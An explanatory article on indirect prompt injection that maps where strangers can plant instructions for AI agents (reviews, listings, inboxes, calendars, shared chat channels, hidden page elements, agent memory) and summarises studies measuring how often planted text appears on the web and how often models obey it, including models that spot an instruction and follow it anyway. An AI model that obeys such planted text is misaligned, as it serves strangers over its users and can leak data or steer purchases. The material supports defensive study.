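# Where attackers can plant instructions for LLM agents: web pages, reviews, comments, inboxes and shared chat channels

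## How can text written by a stranger end up instructing an AI agent?

Indirect prompt injection is an attack on AI systems that read other people's text. The attacker doesn't need access to the system itself, and instead writes instructions into something the system will read while working for someone else, such as a web page, a product review, an email or a message in a company chat channel. If the attack works, the system does something its user never asked for, like recommending the wrong product or sending private files to an outsider.

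The systems most at risk are agents, which are language models that can call tools, such as search, mail or a browser, to carry out a user's task. The model itself only continues a text, one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, and software around it turns some of that output into action. *The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes the cycle. The model receives the user's request and a system prompt, which holds the developer's standing instructions. It may look up documents in a database and write out some reasoning. Then it outputs a tool call, which names a tool and gives the details needed to run it. The software runs the tool and adds the result, such as a page of search results or the body of an email, to the text the model has so far. Then the cycle starts again.

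Many ordinary products are web agents. *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (2026) applies the term to browsers that navigate pages on their own, chatbot search features, and small custom programs that watch a shop's listings for changes.

### Why the model gets one stream of text

All of this text sits in the context window. Anthropic's *Context windows* defines it as all the text a model can refer to when it generates a response, a "working memory" separate from the data that trained the model. Tool results count towards it. Anthropic's *How context affects Claude's performance and cost*, a tutorial for beginners, puts the limit for the company's flagship models at a million tokens, or about three copies of *Moby-Dick*, and reminds users that they are not the only ones who fill it. After ten minutes of shopping, an agent's context window may hold twenty words from its user and twenty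 thousand from shops, reviewers and advertisers.

A developer gives the model a list of separate messages, each labeled with its role (system, user, assistant or tool). Hugging Face's *Chat templates*, the documentation for a widely used software library, explains that the library converts this list into a single token sequence, with special tokens marking where each speaker's turn begins. The label on a fetched web page is therefore only a few tokens in the same sequence as the page itself.

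David C (2025), in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a post for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, compares prompt injection with SQL injection, an older attack on databases. In SQL injection, a website builds a database command partly from what a visitor types into a form, and a visitor who types a fragment of a command gets the database to run it. Programmers stopped this with parameterised queries, which pass the visitor's text to the database in a slot that it can never execute. A language model has no such slot because inside it, David C writes, "there is only ever 'next token'", so prompt injection may never be fixed as completely as SQL injection was.

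Developers can train models to resist planted instructions. OpenAI trains its models to rank instructions by origin, with the system prompt first, then the developer, then the user, and tool output last, so a well-trained model should ignore a command that turns up in a web page. OpenAI's *Improving instruction hierarchy in frontier LLMs* (2026) reports that extra training on conflicting instructions raised one model's score on a test of developer-against-user conflicts from 0.76 to 0.91, and also made it more resistant to commands in tool output. Trained models still sometimes fail, whereas a parameterised query guarantees that a database treats input as data.

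Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, offer an explanation of why the habit fails. They trained simple classifiers, called role probes, to identify the role label around a passage from a model's internal activity. The training passages were identical apart from the label, so the probes could learn nothing else. When the researchers ran the probes on a conversation about gardening, style outweighed the label. Text in the style of the model's own reasoning registered as reasoning at 85% with the correct label, at 83% with no labels, and at 85% when labelled as coming from the user. This confusion also predicted behaviour. Across 1,000 attempts to make an agent leak data, the success rate was 2% where the probes measured the least confusion and 70% where they measured the most. If Ye and colleagues are right, a stranger's text can gain a user's authority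 just by sounding like a user.

### Direct and indirect injection

The term "prompt injection" dates from September 2022. In the direct form, the attacker is the user and types the malicious instruction into the ordinary interface. In the indirect form, the instruction reaches the model through content it reads. *Who Is Your Agent Serving?* (2026) describes three parties in the indirect case: a user with a legitimate task, an agent acting for that user, and an outside source that the agent consults. The attacker controls some of the source's content, and the source has no legitimate authority to direct the agent.

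Authority is the key part of the definition, because plenty of harmless text consists of commands. A recipe, for example, tells its reader to preheat the oven. *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security* (2026) says that a prompt inside external data is necessary for an attack but not sufficient. If a user asks an agent to follow a recipe, *Securing LLM Agents Need Intent-to-Execution Integrity* (Qu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) counts the recipe's steps as authorised, within the scope the user delegated. Users rarely spell out that scope. *Beyond Instruction Override* (2026) avoids this problem in its tests by having every user request either settle the decision in question or name the record that settles it, so no other source has the authority to settle it. Real requests are vaguer, and some real cases will remain arguable.

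A review full of invented praise can sway a shopping agent without giving it any command, so a defence that looks for commands will miss it. Qu and colleagues call this judgment manipulation and treat it separately, because the agent doesn't mistake data for an instruction. It reads the review as data, as it has to, and makes a worse decision as a result.

### Greshake and colleagues, 2023

Early discussion of prompt injection assumed that the attacker was the user. Greshake, Endres and colleagues (2023), in *Not what you've signed up for*, dropped that assumption and introduced the term "indirect prompt injection". They argued that once an application retrieves text and passes it to a model, processing that text resembles running code from whoever wrote it, so an attacker could affect other people's systems remotely.

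Greshake and colleagues sorted the ways an attacker can deliver the text. In passive delivery, the attacker puts it in a public source, such as a website or a social media post, and waits for someone's search to retrieve it. Imported code and documentation can also contain it. In active delivery, the attacker sends it to the victim, for example in an email that an assistant or spam filter will process. In user-driven delivery, the attacker tricks the user into entering it. For example, someone copies a snippet from a website and pastes it into a chatbot without noticing that it contains extra text. This case is hard to classify as direct or indirect injection, because the instruction arrives in the user's own message but a stranger wrote it. Greshake and colleagues also list "hidden" injections, such as text inside an image, but hiding is a way to disguise the instruction and can be combined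 with any of these routes.

The researchers built a mock chat application with tools for searching, reading web pages, handling email, looking up contacts and storing notes. They also tested Bing Chat, Microsoft's search assistant at the time, through a browser sidebar that let it read whatever page the user had open. They put instructions in a part of the page's code that a human visitor wouldn't see, and kept the page on their own machine so that nobody else could come across it. Bing Chat then tried to get a researcher playing a journalist to reveal a real name. The mock email assistant forwarded the planted message to people in its user's address book. Bing Chat's filter blocked some instructions when a user typed them but let them through when they came from a page. Results with GitHub Copilot, which completes programmers' code, were weaker, and the effect was much smaller inside larger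 programs.

These demonstrations reported no success rates. The planted text also reached the model every time, because the tools in the mock application returned prepared content and the Bing tests began with the page already open. The demonstrations showed that a model *can* follow a stranger's text, which was the new and important claim, but not how often an agent at work would encounter such text. Chang, Bao and colleagues (2026), in *Overcoming the Retrieval Barrier*, complain that later studies often avoided the same question. They report that ordinary planted text is rarely retrieved in response to natural queries, though a determined attacker can make retrieval more likely.

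### The four-step chain

So an attack has several places to fail. Somebody has to write the text into a source. The agent has to fetch it, which means bringing it into the context window by search, browsing or some other tool. The model has to follow it. And the agent has to be able to do harm once the model has followed it. For one agent on one task, the probability of harm by this route is:

P(harm) = P(written) × P(fetched | written) × P(followed | fetched) × P(harm | followed)

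The vertical bar means "given". The equation is exact because no step can happen without the one before it, and it doesn't assume that the steps are independent. The product of the first two factors is the probability of exposure, which means that a planted instruction enters the context, whether or not the model follows it.

The first factor depends on who has permission to write to the sources the agent can access (as distinct from who can read them), whether anyone moderates those sources, and whether an attacker thinks the effort is worthwhile.

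Whether an agent fetches a stranger's text depends on the user's task, how search ranks the source, how far the agent reads, which tools have been switched on by whoever set up the agent, and when in the task the text would appear. In the 20 scenarios tested in *Depth-Dependent Indirect Prompt Injection in Tool-Calling ReAct Agents* (2026), over the first three turns, each extra turn before the planted text was due to appear cut the odds of a successful attack to roughly a third. Text due late in a task often never reached the agent.

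Whether the model follows the text depends on its training, the wording, what else is in the context, and perhaps the kind of place where the text came from. The final factor depends on what the agent can do and the checks on those powers. OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) borrows two terms from security engineering: an attacker needs a source, which is a way to influence the system, and a sink, which is a capability that becomes dangerous in the wrong context. The final factor is smaller for an agent that must ask before it sends data to a third party than for one that needn't, even if the same model runs both. An agent can also take the first step of an attack without completing it. *ANGLER* (Huang, Lu and colleagues, 2026), which tested eight web agents on nine simulated websites, therefore measures separately whether the agent clicks the planted button or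 link and whether the change the attacker wanted is in place on the website when the run ends.

Splitting the probability like this has precedents, and one of them shows how it can separate effects that look the same in the overall success rate. In *Workspace Topology as an Attack Vector in Agentic Coding Assistants*, Day, Yadlapalli and colleagues (2026) planted an instruction to run a harmless script in 100 code repositories, then asked a coding agent to explain each one. They expressed the attack success rate, the share of runs in which the attacker's goal is achieved, as reachability (how often the agent opened the file containing the instruction) times compliance (how often it then ran the script). These correspond closely to the two middle factors of the chain. In the repositories with the simplest structure, reachability was 92.1% and compliance was 47.6%, for a success rate of 44.0%.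 In the most modular ones, they were 86.0% and 30.6%, for a success rate of 26.5%, so most of the drop came from compliance. Putting the file deeper in the folders also lowered the success rate, from 38% at the second level to 24% at the third, but there compliance stayed near 40% and the agent opened the file less often.

The chain also helps in interpreting published rates. Many tests fix the early factors at 100%. For some of its attacks, *Your Agent, Their Asset* (2026) loads the poisoned content into the agent's files before the session starts. This is a sensible way to isolate the last stage, but the resulting rate doesn't measure how often an attack would reach that stage in ordinary use. We also can't safely multiply the rate at which agents fetch planted text in one study by the rate at which they follow it in another. *Hidden in Memory* (2026), which studies false entries in an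 assistant's long-term memory, uses an equals sign where its rates come from the same retrieval set-up and an approximation sign where it borrows one from a different set-up.

*The Promptware Kill Chain* (2026) uses finer divisions, separating out what may happen after the model has followed the text, such as persistence across sessions and spread to other systems. The four-step version combines all of that in its last step, which is simpler but puts a bad shopping tip in the same category as an email that forwards itself.

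### A toaster review

Suppose someone asks an assistant to compare three toasters. On the shop's page for one of them, a reviewer comments on browning, then asks any AI reading the page to rank that toaster first. OpenAI's *Understanding prompt injections* (2025) describes a similar case with holiday listings, where a comment or review steers the assistant to the wrong listing.

The planted review is on the page because the shop lets any customer post and no moderator has removed it. The assistant searches, opens the page and reads the reviews along with the price. The attack would have failed if it had read only the specifications. The review is now in the context window, a few thousand tokens after the user's request. The model may treat it as something a customer wrote, and perhaps warn the user about it, or it may follow the review and rank the Crumbleford first. If the assistant can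 only write a comparison, the worst outcome is bad advice, which the user can ignore, but an assistant that can pay with a saved card might buy the toaster.

This example uses invented numbers to show how the factors combine. The review is already up, so the first factor is 1. Suppose the assistant reads it in 30% of such comparisons, the model follows it in 10% of those, and half of the users who get the skewed advice buy the toaster. Multiplying the factors gives 1 × 0.3 × 0.1 × 0.5, or 1.5%. That's a small chance for any one shopper, but if 10,000 shoppers asked the same question, they would buy about 150 Crumblefords because of one review. A moderator who deleted the review beforehand would protect all 10,000, while a better-trained model would protect only the shoppers who use it.

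## Who can write to a source, and who can read it?

An attacker who wants to plant an instruction in a source needs only permission to write to it. Strangers can't read a private inbox, for example, but anyone who has the address can send mail to it. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) defines the attacker as someone who plants text in content "to which they have write access". *Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents* (2026) lists emails, web pages, shared documents and comments on GitHub issues together as things an attacker may partly control, although they differ widely in who can read them.

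An injectable source is any source that an agent reads and an attacker can write to. It is publicly writable if anyone can add text, as with an open wiki. A private source is one that only authorised people can read, but outsiders may still be able to write to it. For example, Google Chat, a workplace messaging service, accepts conversation invitations from anyone by default. In December 2025, Google gave users a setting that sends invitations from unknown outsiders to spam, but invitations from people in the user's own organisation can still get through (Google, 2025).

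### Read and write permissions

The table's calendar and channel rows draw on documentation for Google Calendar and Slack, a workplace chat service. The other rows describe common arrangements, and individual sites differ.

| Source | Who can write by default | Who can read | Can the attacker aim at one victim? | How long the text lasts | Who moderates it | Is the author traceable? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
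| Attacker's own page | The attacker | Anyone | Only by getting the victim to visit | As long as the attacker keeps it up | Nobody on the page; hosts and search engines may drop it | Sometimes, through hosting records |
| Review | Customers, or anyone with an account | Anyone | No, but can choose a product | Until someone removes it | The shop or review site | To an account, perhaps a purchase |
| Comment | Anyone with an account, sometimes anyone at all | Anyone | No, but can choose a page | Until someone removes it | The site or the page's owner | To an account, often a disposable one |
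| Wiki article | Anyone, on an open wiki | Anyone | No, but can choose a topic | Until another editor removes it | Other editors | To an account or network address |
| Job or product listing | The employer or seller | Anyone | No, but can choose a market | While the listing runs | The job board or marketplace | To a business account |
| Inbox | Anyone with the address | The owner | Yes | Until the owner deletes it | A spam filter, then the owner | To an address, which may be forged |
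| Calendar | Anyone with the address, or known senders only, depending on the account | The owner and people they share it with | Yes | Until someone removes the event | The owner and, in part, mail filters | To a sending account |
| Support ticket or web form | Anyone | Support staff | Yes, one organisation | As long as the organisation keeps tickets | Support staff | To whatever contact details the sender typed |
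| Workspace-wide channel | All members | All members | Yes, one organisation | The life of the workspace, on paid plans | Owners and administrators | To a member's account |
| Invitation-only channel | People a member has added | The same people | Yes, one team | The life of the workspace, on paid plans | Owners and administrators | To a member's or guest's account |
| Channel shared with another company | Invited people from both companies | The same people | Yes, one partnership | Depends on each company's settings | Both companies' administrators | To an account at one of the companies |
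| Shared document | People with editing or commenting rights | People with access | Yes, one group | Until someone edits it out | The owner | Usually, through version history |
| Log file | Programs, which may copy in strangers' text | Technical staff | Yes, one organisation | Until the system deletes old logs | Usually nobody | Sometimes, to a network address |

The calendar row has no single default. Google's *Manage invitations in Calendar* lists three settings: events appear automatically from everyone, only from known senders, or only after the user has responded by email. Calendly's customer guide, *How to allow Google Calendar invitations from unknown senders*, treats the known-senders setting as the default. Note's *New admin controls for adding invitations to Google Calendar*, a third-party summary of an August 2026 change, says the default is "From everyone". Both could be right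 for different accounts, because administrators can choose a default for their own organisation, as Google's *Automatically add events to calendars* explains. Brown University switched its default from everyone to known senders in March 2026 because scammers were putting events straight onto people's calendars, often without an accompanying email (Grossi, 2026, *Google Calendaring with Outside Collaborators*). Under the known-senders setting, a stranger's invitation arrives as an email instead, so an agent that reads both mail and calendar can still fetch it.

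In Slack, a "public" channel is one that any member of the workspace, but not a guest, can find and join. Its messages also appear in every member's search results, so an agent searching on an employee's behalf may fetch text from a channel that the employee has never opened. This happened in a 2024 attack on Slack AI, Slack's own assistant. According to Slack's *Use the general channel to share announcements*, every member automatically joins the general channel, can't leave it, and can post there by default.

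Planted text can also stay in Slack for a long time before someone asks a question that retrieves it. Paid plans keep messages for the life of the workspace unless someone changes the setting, while free workspaces can be set to keep them for either 90 days or a year. Another setting controls whether Slack keeps a history of edits and deletions. Without that history, an attacker can delete a planted message and leave no record of the deletion, so an investigator may be unable to reconstruct what happened.

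### Four classes of source

Sorting by both permissions gives four classes, each with an example here:

| | Anyone can read | Only authorised people can read |
|---|---|---|
| Outsiders can write | Product review | Inbox |
| Only authorised people can write | Seller's product listing | Invitation-only channel |

Comments and open wikis are like the review in who can write to them and who can read them. Support tickets, web forms, many log files and calendars that accept every invitation are like the inbox. In all three kinds of workplace channel, someone has to let each writer in, but in a channel shared with another company, that person may work for the other company.

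For marketplace listings and the attacker's own page, who can write to the source depends on how much of the web counts as the source. Only the seller can edit a particular listing, but if almost anyone can register as a seller, outsiders can add listings to the marketplace. An agent that a user sends to one named listing is therefore reading a source that only the seller can write to, while an agent that searches the whole marketplace is effectively reading one that is open to outsiders. Similarly, only the attacker can edit the attacker's page, but anyone can put up a new page without permission.

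### Who the attacker is

An anonymous stranger can write to any source that accepts outside text. Reviews and inboxes differ mostly in whom they let an attacker target. A review reaches whoever asks about that product, while an email reaches a named person. EchoLeak, a 2025 attack on Microsoft 365 Copilot, began with an email. Attempting either in bulk takes little effort. *Quarantined, but still on your calendar* (Zorz, 2026) gives figures from the security company Check Point for malicious calendar invitations: a few thousand a month in April 2026, more than 118,000 in September, and more than 740,000 in the first two weeks of October. These were phishing messages aimed at people, not instructions for agents, but they show that attackers will use write access to calendars on a large scale once they find it useful.

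Customers and sellers have a little more to lose from a ban, because a reviewer may need to have bought something and a seller may need a business account with payment details. Such records also give the site a starting point for an investigation.

A correspondent is someone who already exchanges messages with the victim. Filters that separate known from unknown senders don't stop this attacker. Google counts a sender as known if they are in the user's contacts, belong to the same organisation or have previously interacted with the user, so one harmless exchange about a delivery date might be enough.

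Guests, who might be contractors or clients, have access to the workspace itself. Slack lets them send messages and upload files but not join public channels freely. Guests with access to several channels can also send invitations to private channels and start group messages with members who share a channel with them, according to *Explore workspace level non administrative account types*, a training page from Slack's parent company, Salesforce.

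When companies share a channel, the host company no longer decides alone who can write in it. Slack lets the host invite outsiders either to post only or to post and invite others. With the second kind of invitation, a partner's project manager whom the host trusts could add six colleagues it knows nothing about. The host can't rely on its own deletion schedule to remove their messages later, because each company's retention settings apply only to messages from its own members, according to Slack's *Edit message retention settings for specific conversations*.

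Employees can write to the most restricted sources and may know which questions colleagues ask their assistants. But they post under their real names and could lose their jobs if caught, so account controls probably deter them more than other attackers.

They help much less against a stolen account, because its holder has all of the employee's permissions and the audit trail points to the wrong person. Attackers can also use open sources to steal accounts. According to Zorz, several of the calendar campaigns that Check Point identified used fake meetings to collect Microsoft passwords, so a stranger who starts with only an email address might later post as a trusted colleague.

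### A seller's own listing

Sellers can legitimately edit their own listings, and shoppers expect the text to be promotional. A seller becomes an attacker when it writes instructions to the shopper's agent into the listing, for example to keep a comparison centred on the seller's blender.

*Who Is Your Agent Serving?*, from October 2026, tested what such a seller could achieve with proactive agents, which offer suggestions without a separate request each time. The seller could write only text attached to its own product. It couldn't alter the public facts about any product, see the user's private notes or change the agent's tools. The planted text told the agent, in general terms, to keep this product in focus, connect it to whatever the agent knew about the user, and offer help with the next step. Since the text contained nothing about any particular user, the seller could reuse it for everyone.

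The researchers ran 144 test cases in each of three simulated environments, with GPT-5 as the assistant and six models in turn as the simulated user. Each case offered three candidates, and only the seller's text changed between the clean and attacked runs. Averaged over the six models, the attack raised the share of cases in which the user chose the seller's product from 9.5% to 86.9% in one environment, from 15.9% to 62.8% in another, and from 27.0% to 60.6% in the third.

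Most of the gain in the first environment came from combining the seller's directions with the user's own information. When GPT-5 played the user, the direction to focus on the product raised the product's selection rate from 11.8% to 43.8%. Adding the direction to connect it to the user's circumstances raised the rate to 79.9%, and adding an offer of help raised it to 88.2%. Without the personal connection, the offer of help didn't improve on the focus direction alone. The seller never learned what the user's notes contained, but the agent was allowed to read them and used them to write a better sales pitch for the seller.

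These rates come from models playing users, and real shoppers may be harder or easier to persuade. But in a separate replay of 43 cases, the simulated users rejected every proposal whose configuration didn't match their needs, however long the accompanying argument. The attack also worked less well when the seller's product was worse than its rivals on quality and cost, and the tests never included a product that clearly failed the user's core requirements. So this is evidence about steering people between plausible options, which may be enough for a seller.

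It also creates a problem for moderators, because the facts in the listing can all be true and the product can be a reasonable choice. A marketplace that checks listings for false claims would then find none, so it would have to look for text addressed to agents instead.

### When text moves between sources

A source's permissions show who can write to it directly, but not whose text can be copied into it. A job applicant can't post in a company's invitation-only hiring channel, but a recruiter can upload the applicant's CV there, along with any instructions it contains. The channel then lists the recruiter as the poster, so an agent that judges text by who posted it would trust the CV's text as much as the recruiter's own messages.

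For security purposes, then, a source has more writers than its access list shows:

effective writers of a source = its direct writers + the effective writers of every source from which people or programs copy text into it

The definition refers to itself because text can move more than once, for example from a web page to an email, then to a shared document, then to a summary. Strangers can get text into a source if even one regular route leads there from another source open to them. An attacker may not be able to use that route at will, because someone still has to choose that CV or forward that email, and each extra step adds a chance that the text will be dropped or rewritten.

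Attackers can get text into some restricted sources without a person's help. A web server may log details that each visitor's software sends, so a stranger can add text to a file that only engineers can open. Wang and colleagues list log files and agents' memories among the places where recent studies have hidden instructions. *Who Is Your Agent Serving?* describes an attack called MINJA, in which an attacker with no direct access to an agent's memory adds false records to it just by sending the agent queries. The agent then retrieves those records when a later user asks a question.

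Text can also escape moderation when it moves from one place to another. A calendar invitation, for example, reaches the inbox and the calendar through different systems. Zorz quotes a Sublime Security engineer's warning that a mail filter may quarantine the message while the meeting still appears on the calendar. If security staff then remove only the email, the calendar copy remains. Google (2026) has added an option for recipients to block a person in Google Calendar, which removes the current event and stops new invitations from that person.

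Copying data can also remove its read permissions. In *Agents That Know Too Much*, a survey of privacy in agents, Lahjouji and Colaco (2026) point out that a database usually has rules about who may see which rows, but a spreadsheet or document usually has none of its own, and an agent can read in full any file it can open. One agent may therefore be able to read both an exported customer table and a stranger's uploaded CV in the same folder.

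### Are private sources safer?

There is a good argument that they are, provided that "private" refers to writing. Suppose each person who can write to a source has a small, independent chance *q* of planting an instruction in it. With *n* writers, the chance that at least one does so is:

P(written) = 1 − (1 − *q*)^*n*

If *q* were one in 100,000 (an invented figure), a workspace of 200 people would have about a 0.2% chance of containing a planted instruction, and a site with a million writers would almost certainly contain one. Named accounts and audit logs should lower *q* further, because an employee who expects to be identified has a reason not to plant one. Stolen accounts and copied text weaken this argument, but it still holds.

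An inbox has one authorised reader, but anyone who can find the address can write to it. Passwords and encryption don't change that. Moving an agent from the open web to a mailbox because the mailbox is private limits who can read the messages, but attackers can still send the agent instructions.

The case against private sources rests on what an agent can do after it reads the planted text. *Kernel-Layer Runtime Defense for LLM Agents Against Indirect Prompt Injection* (2026) compares the problem to the "confused deputy", a long-standing idea in computer security in which someone without privileges tricks a privileged program into misusing its privileges. Here, an attacker who can't open the victim's files tricks an agent that can. Lahjouji and Colaco add that agents often hold broader permissions than any single task requires, so a misdirected agent can reach data unrelated to the request.

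This risk depends on what the agent can access. If an assistant can read mail and browse the web, a planted web page puts the mail at risk just as a planted email does. Private sources look worse because an agent that reads them must have access to private data, while one that reads only public pages might have none.

The other objection does concern the source, because colleagues write to each other largely to ask for things, and a useful workplace agent has to act on some of those requests. If a user says "do what Priya asked for in the project channel", the agent can't treat everything in the channel as mere information. Wang and colleagues call these context-dependent tasks, since the agent must decide what to do from what it finds along the way. They tested eight defences and concluded that many had looked effective in earlier benchmarks because they suppressed the content the agent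 reads, which doesn't work when the task depends on that content. A planted request such as "Please send the latest figures to the auditors" looks normal in a finance channel, whereas a command to an AI looks out of place in a product review. A model may be more inclined to follow the normal-looking request, especially if the deployer (whoever set up the agent) has declared the channel trusted.

If a model follows planted text from the web 2% of the time, its greater inclination to follow a colleague's text can raise that rate at most fiftyfold, to 100%. If restricting who can write to a channel cuts the chance of planted text by a larger factor, as it would in the invented example above, attacks will succeed less often there, provided the agent is no more likely to fetch the text and has the same powers in both cases. This comparison doesn't account for the severity of each attack, and leaking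 a payroll file does much more harm than buying a poor toaster.

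## What is planted on public web pages, and how common is it?

The comparison of open and restricted sources used an invented figure for how often somebody plants an instruction. Researchers have begun to replace that figure with counts for public web pages, because anyone can download an archive of the web and search it. Planted instructions are rare in these counts, and most come from the people who run the sites, many of whom want to drive AI systems away.

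### What a page can carry

When a browser requests a page, the server sends back some HTTP headers, which are short technical notes about the response, and then the page's HTML code. A site operator can address an agent in the visible text, where people will read it too, or in places that most visitors never see:

- text that the page's styling hides, such as white letters on a white background
- HTML comments, which are notes that programmers leave in the code and browsers ignore
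- metadata, such as the description that appears when someone shares a link
- structured data, a block of labelled facts (name, price, publisher) for search engines, often in a format called JSON-LD
- the HTTP headers themselves, to which an operator can add fields of its own invention

Hidden text is much older than AI agents. Walsh (2026) recalls in *Prompt Injections Just Proved Something SEO Has Known For 25 Years* that people used white-on-white text to climb search rankings 25 years ago. It has now turned up in a US court filing.

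An agent rarely receives all of this, because software first converts the page into a form that is easier for a model to read. The conversion can remove a planted instruction or make it look more ordinary. *Hidden prompts in web content* (Saxton, 2026) describes a small test with a fake council page about bin collections. The page contained six instructions to AI readers: one in visible text, three in text hidden by styling, one in an HTML comment, and one in an image's alt text, the description that screen readers read aloud. A text extractor keeps a page's text and ignores its styling, so the visible instruction and the three hidden ones reached the model looking just like the text about collection days. The extractor dropped the comment and the alt text. Saxton then asked about the bins by three routes, and each time the system gave the right price, listed the four instructions as untrusted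 and acted on none of them.

The table shows what usually happens in four common formats. A raw response is everything the server sent, including headers. A snapshot is a structured outline of the page as the browser rendered it.

| Where the instruction is | Plain text | HTML | Raw response | Snapshot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visible text | Stays | Stays | Stays | Stays |
| Text hidden by styling | Stays, and looks ordinary | Stays, often with the code that hides it | Stays, often with the code that hides it | Depends on how the page hides it |
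| HTML comment | Drops out | Stays | Stays | Drops out |
| Metadata | Mostly drops out | Stays | Stays | Mostly drops out |
| Structured data | Usually drops out | Stays | Stays | Drops out |
| HTTP header | Drops out | Drops out | Stays | Drops out |

Some agents work from screenshots instead. They see roughly what a person sees, so they miss most hidden text but can read words in images.

### A search of 1.2 billion pages

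The most detailed count is in *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (April 2026). The researchers searched about half of the October 2025 snapshot of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. That half contained 1.2 billion URLs on 24.8 million hosts (a host is roughly one website). They looked for 3,963 phrases typical of prompt injection, which they had collected from published attacks and then varied.

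The search produced 27,860 matches, many from tutorials and news articles about prompt injection. Two reviewers grouped similar matches, opened representative pages in a browser, and kept a match only if the text worked as an instruction to an automated reader. They accepted every match in an HTTP header because such phrases have no ordinary use there. That left 12,075 instances on 9,676 pages and 285 hosts.

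The researchers also searched Censys and Shodan, two services that scan machines connected to the internet, including some that no web page links to. This brought the total to 15,387 instances on 11,722 pages. The extra cases help describe what people plant but not how common it is, because the researchers retrieved only pages that already contained a suspicious phrase.

For the Common Crawl cases, they sorted the instances by author:

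| Who wrote it | Instances | Pages | Hosts |
|---|---|---|---|
| The site's operator | 9,731 (80.6%) | 7,491 | 179 |
| A contributor, such as an employer posting a job | 2,124 (17.6%) | 2,058 | 25 |
| A user, for example in a comment | 220 (1.8%) | 127 | 81 |

Site operators account for most affected pages, partly because they can add a header to every page of a site at once. Hosts where operators planted the instructions have about 42 affected pages each, while hosts where users planted them have fewer than two. User-generated content therefore makes up a much larger share of affected hosts, over a quarter, than of affected pages.

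A few sites also strongly affect the overall figures. The researchers grouped the 15,387 instances into 363 templates, 54 of which covered 95% of instances. Five of the ten most widespread templates appeared on only one or two hosts each but together made up 28% of all instances. Another template, which tells the model to repeat a fixed string indefinitely, appeared on 1,018 hosts, half of all hosts. Its counts almost exactly match those for a custom header called X-LLM, so a single operator or piece of software may be responsible for all of them.

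### What the text asks for

The largest group, with 8,894 instances, is meant to disrupt whatever system reads the page, mostly through demands for junk such as random numbers. In 4,093 instances, the aim is to protect personal information or copyrighted work. A further aim, in 3,096, is to expose bots, for instance by telling any AI that fills in a form to include a telltale phrase. Another 1,521 are meant to win favourable treatment, such as praise, citations or links, including 48 that promote a job candidate. Only 13, on ten pages, are attempts to obtain secrets such as a system prompt or access keys. The remaining category contains 2,632 instances with no clear purpose. Some instances belong to several categories, so the figures add up to more than the total.

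The researchers class disruption as offensive, but some of it looks like self-defence. The most common template in the collection is a demand for random numbers. A notice filed under data protection opens with the same demand, then says that anyone who trains a model on the site gives up all their intellectual property. Whoever wrote it presumably wanted to spoil a scraper's data rather than harm a particular user.

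About 99% of the instances contain a command for the model to abandon its current task. This figure partly reflects the search method, because many of the search phrases were commands of that kind. Invented praise that contains no command wouldn't have matched.

### How much of it is hidden, and for how long

About 70% of the instances were in places that browsers never display. The researchers checked the rest by loading the pages in a browser in January 2026. Of 4,608 instances in ordinary page elements, 2,703 were hidden, 236 were visible, 1,583 were no longer there, and the remainder were on pages that wouldn't load. So 92% of those still present were hidden. But "hidden" included any text with a contrast ratio below 4.5, the minimum that accessibility guidelines set for ordinary text, so some pale but readable text probably counted as hidden.

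The researchers also looked up older copies of the Common Crawl pages in the Internet Archive. Of the pages with a copy from three months earlier, 93.1% already contained a planted instruction. The figure was 77.3% at six months and 65.8% at twelve. This suggests that planted text lasts a long time, but the method only covers pages that still had it in October 2025, so it misses text that someone planted and removed before then. The browser check followed instances forward in time and suggests that planted text is less durable. About a third of the instances in page elements had gone by January, in some cases because a listing had expired or someone had changed a form.

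### One page in 124,000

Of 1.2 billion pages in Common Crawl, 9,676 are affected, which is about 0.0008%, or one in 124,000. About one page in 9.4 million has an instruction planted by a user.

The true rate is almost certainly higher. The search relied on explicit English phrases, so it missed disguised wording, most other languages and text inside images. Common Crawl leaves out pages behind logins and most social media, so the count could easily miss a Reddit thread containing planted instructions. A site operator can also show planted text only to visitors that look like AI agents and give the archive's crawler a clean page.

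The risk for a particular task also depends on which pages the agent opens. If an agent read 20 random pages per task, it would open an affected page about once in 6,200 tasks, but agents open pages that seem relevant to a request. Rates were lower among the 10,000 most popular domains, which should make exposure rarer. They were higher for job listings and shopping, even on some popular sites, and people ask agents to help with both. An attacker who gets a page to the top of the results for one query could make exposure very likely for anyone who asks it. However, 45% of the Common Crawl instances were in operators' HTTP headers, which don't reach an agent that receives only the page's text.

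### Do models follow it?

The researchers drew 100 distinct planted instructions from their collection, gave the page containing each one to 13 models in four formats, and asked for a summary. They checked all 5,200 answers by hand.

| Format | Model followed the planted text | Model gave no usable answer |
|---|---|---|
| Plain text | 3.9% | 0.7% |
| HTML | 1.1% | 20.3% |
| Raw response | 0.2% | 25.8% |
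| Snapshot | 1.1% | 3.5% |

They attribute the gap to HTML showing the model where the text came from. A command inside a comment or an invisible box looks suspicious, while in plain text it looks like part of the article. They also warn that HTML and raw responses are long enough to overflow some models' context windows, so a low rate may only mean that the model failed before it could follow the command. But such failures can't account for much of the gap unless they were concentrated among models that would otherwise have complied. Leaving out the failed runs raises the HTML rate only from 1.1% to about 1.4%.

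Converting a page to plain text removes headers and comments, so if the 100 instructions were at all typical, some never reached the model in that format. The 3.9% figure for plain text would then reflect two of the four steps in the chain: whether the instruction reached the model and whether the model followed it. Models that received the instruction would have followed it more than 3.9% of the time.

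Small models, with up to 8 billion parameters, followed 8.0% of the instructions in plain text, while the other groups followed between 2.4% and 3.4%. The two closed-source models, GPT-5.4 and ByteDance's Seed 2.0 mini, followed the planted text in 5 of their 800 runs across all formats and pointed it out in a quarter of the 800. In six of the 5,200 runs, a model identified the instruction and obeyed it anyway, for example by switching to German.

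These models had no tools and a single task, so the trials show only that crude text from the real web can occasionally change a summary. An agent with a payment card might behave differently, and so might a model that reads text tailored to its task.

### Google's scan

Google searched several monthly snapshots of the same archive, each with two to three billion pages, and published the results in April 2026. It first searched for common phrases, then used its Gemini model to judge whether each passage fitted the page around it, and finished with human review. Like the academic researchers, Google found that most initial matches came from pages that discuss prompt injection.

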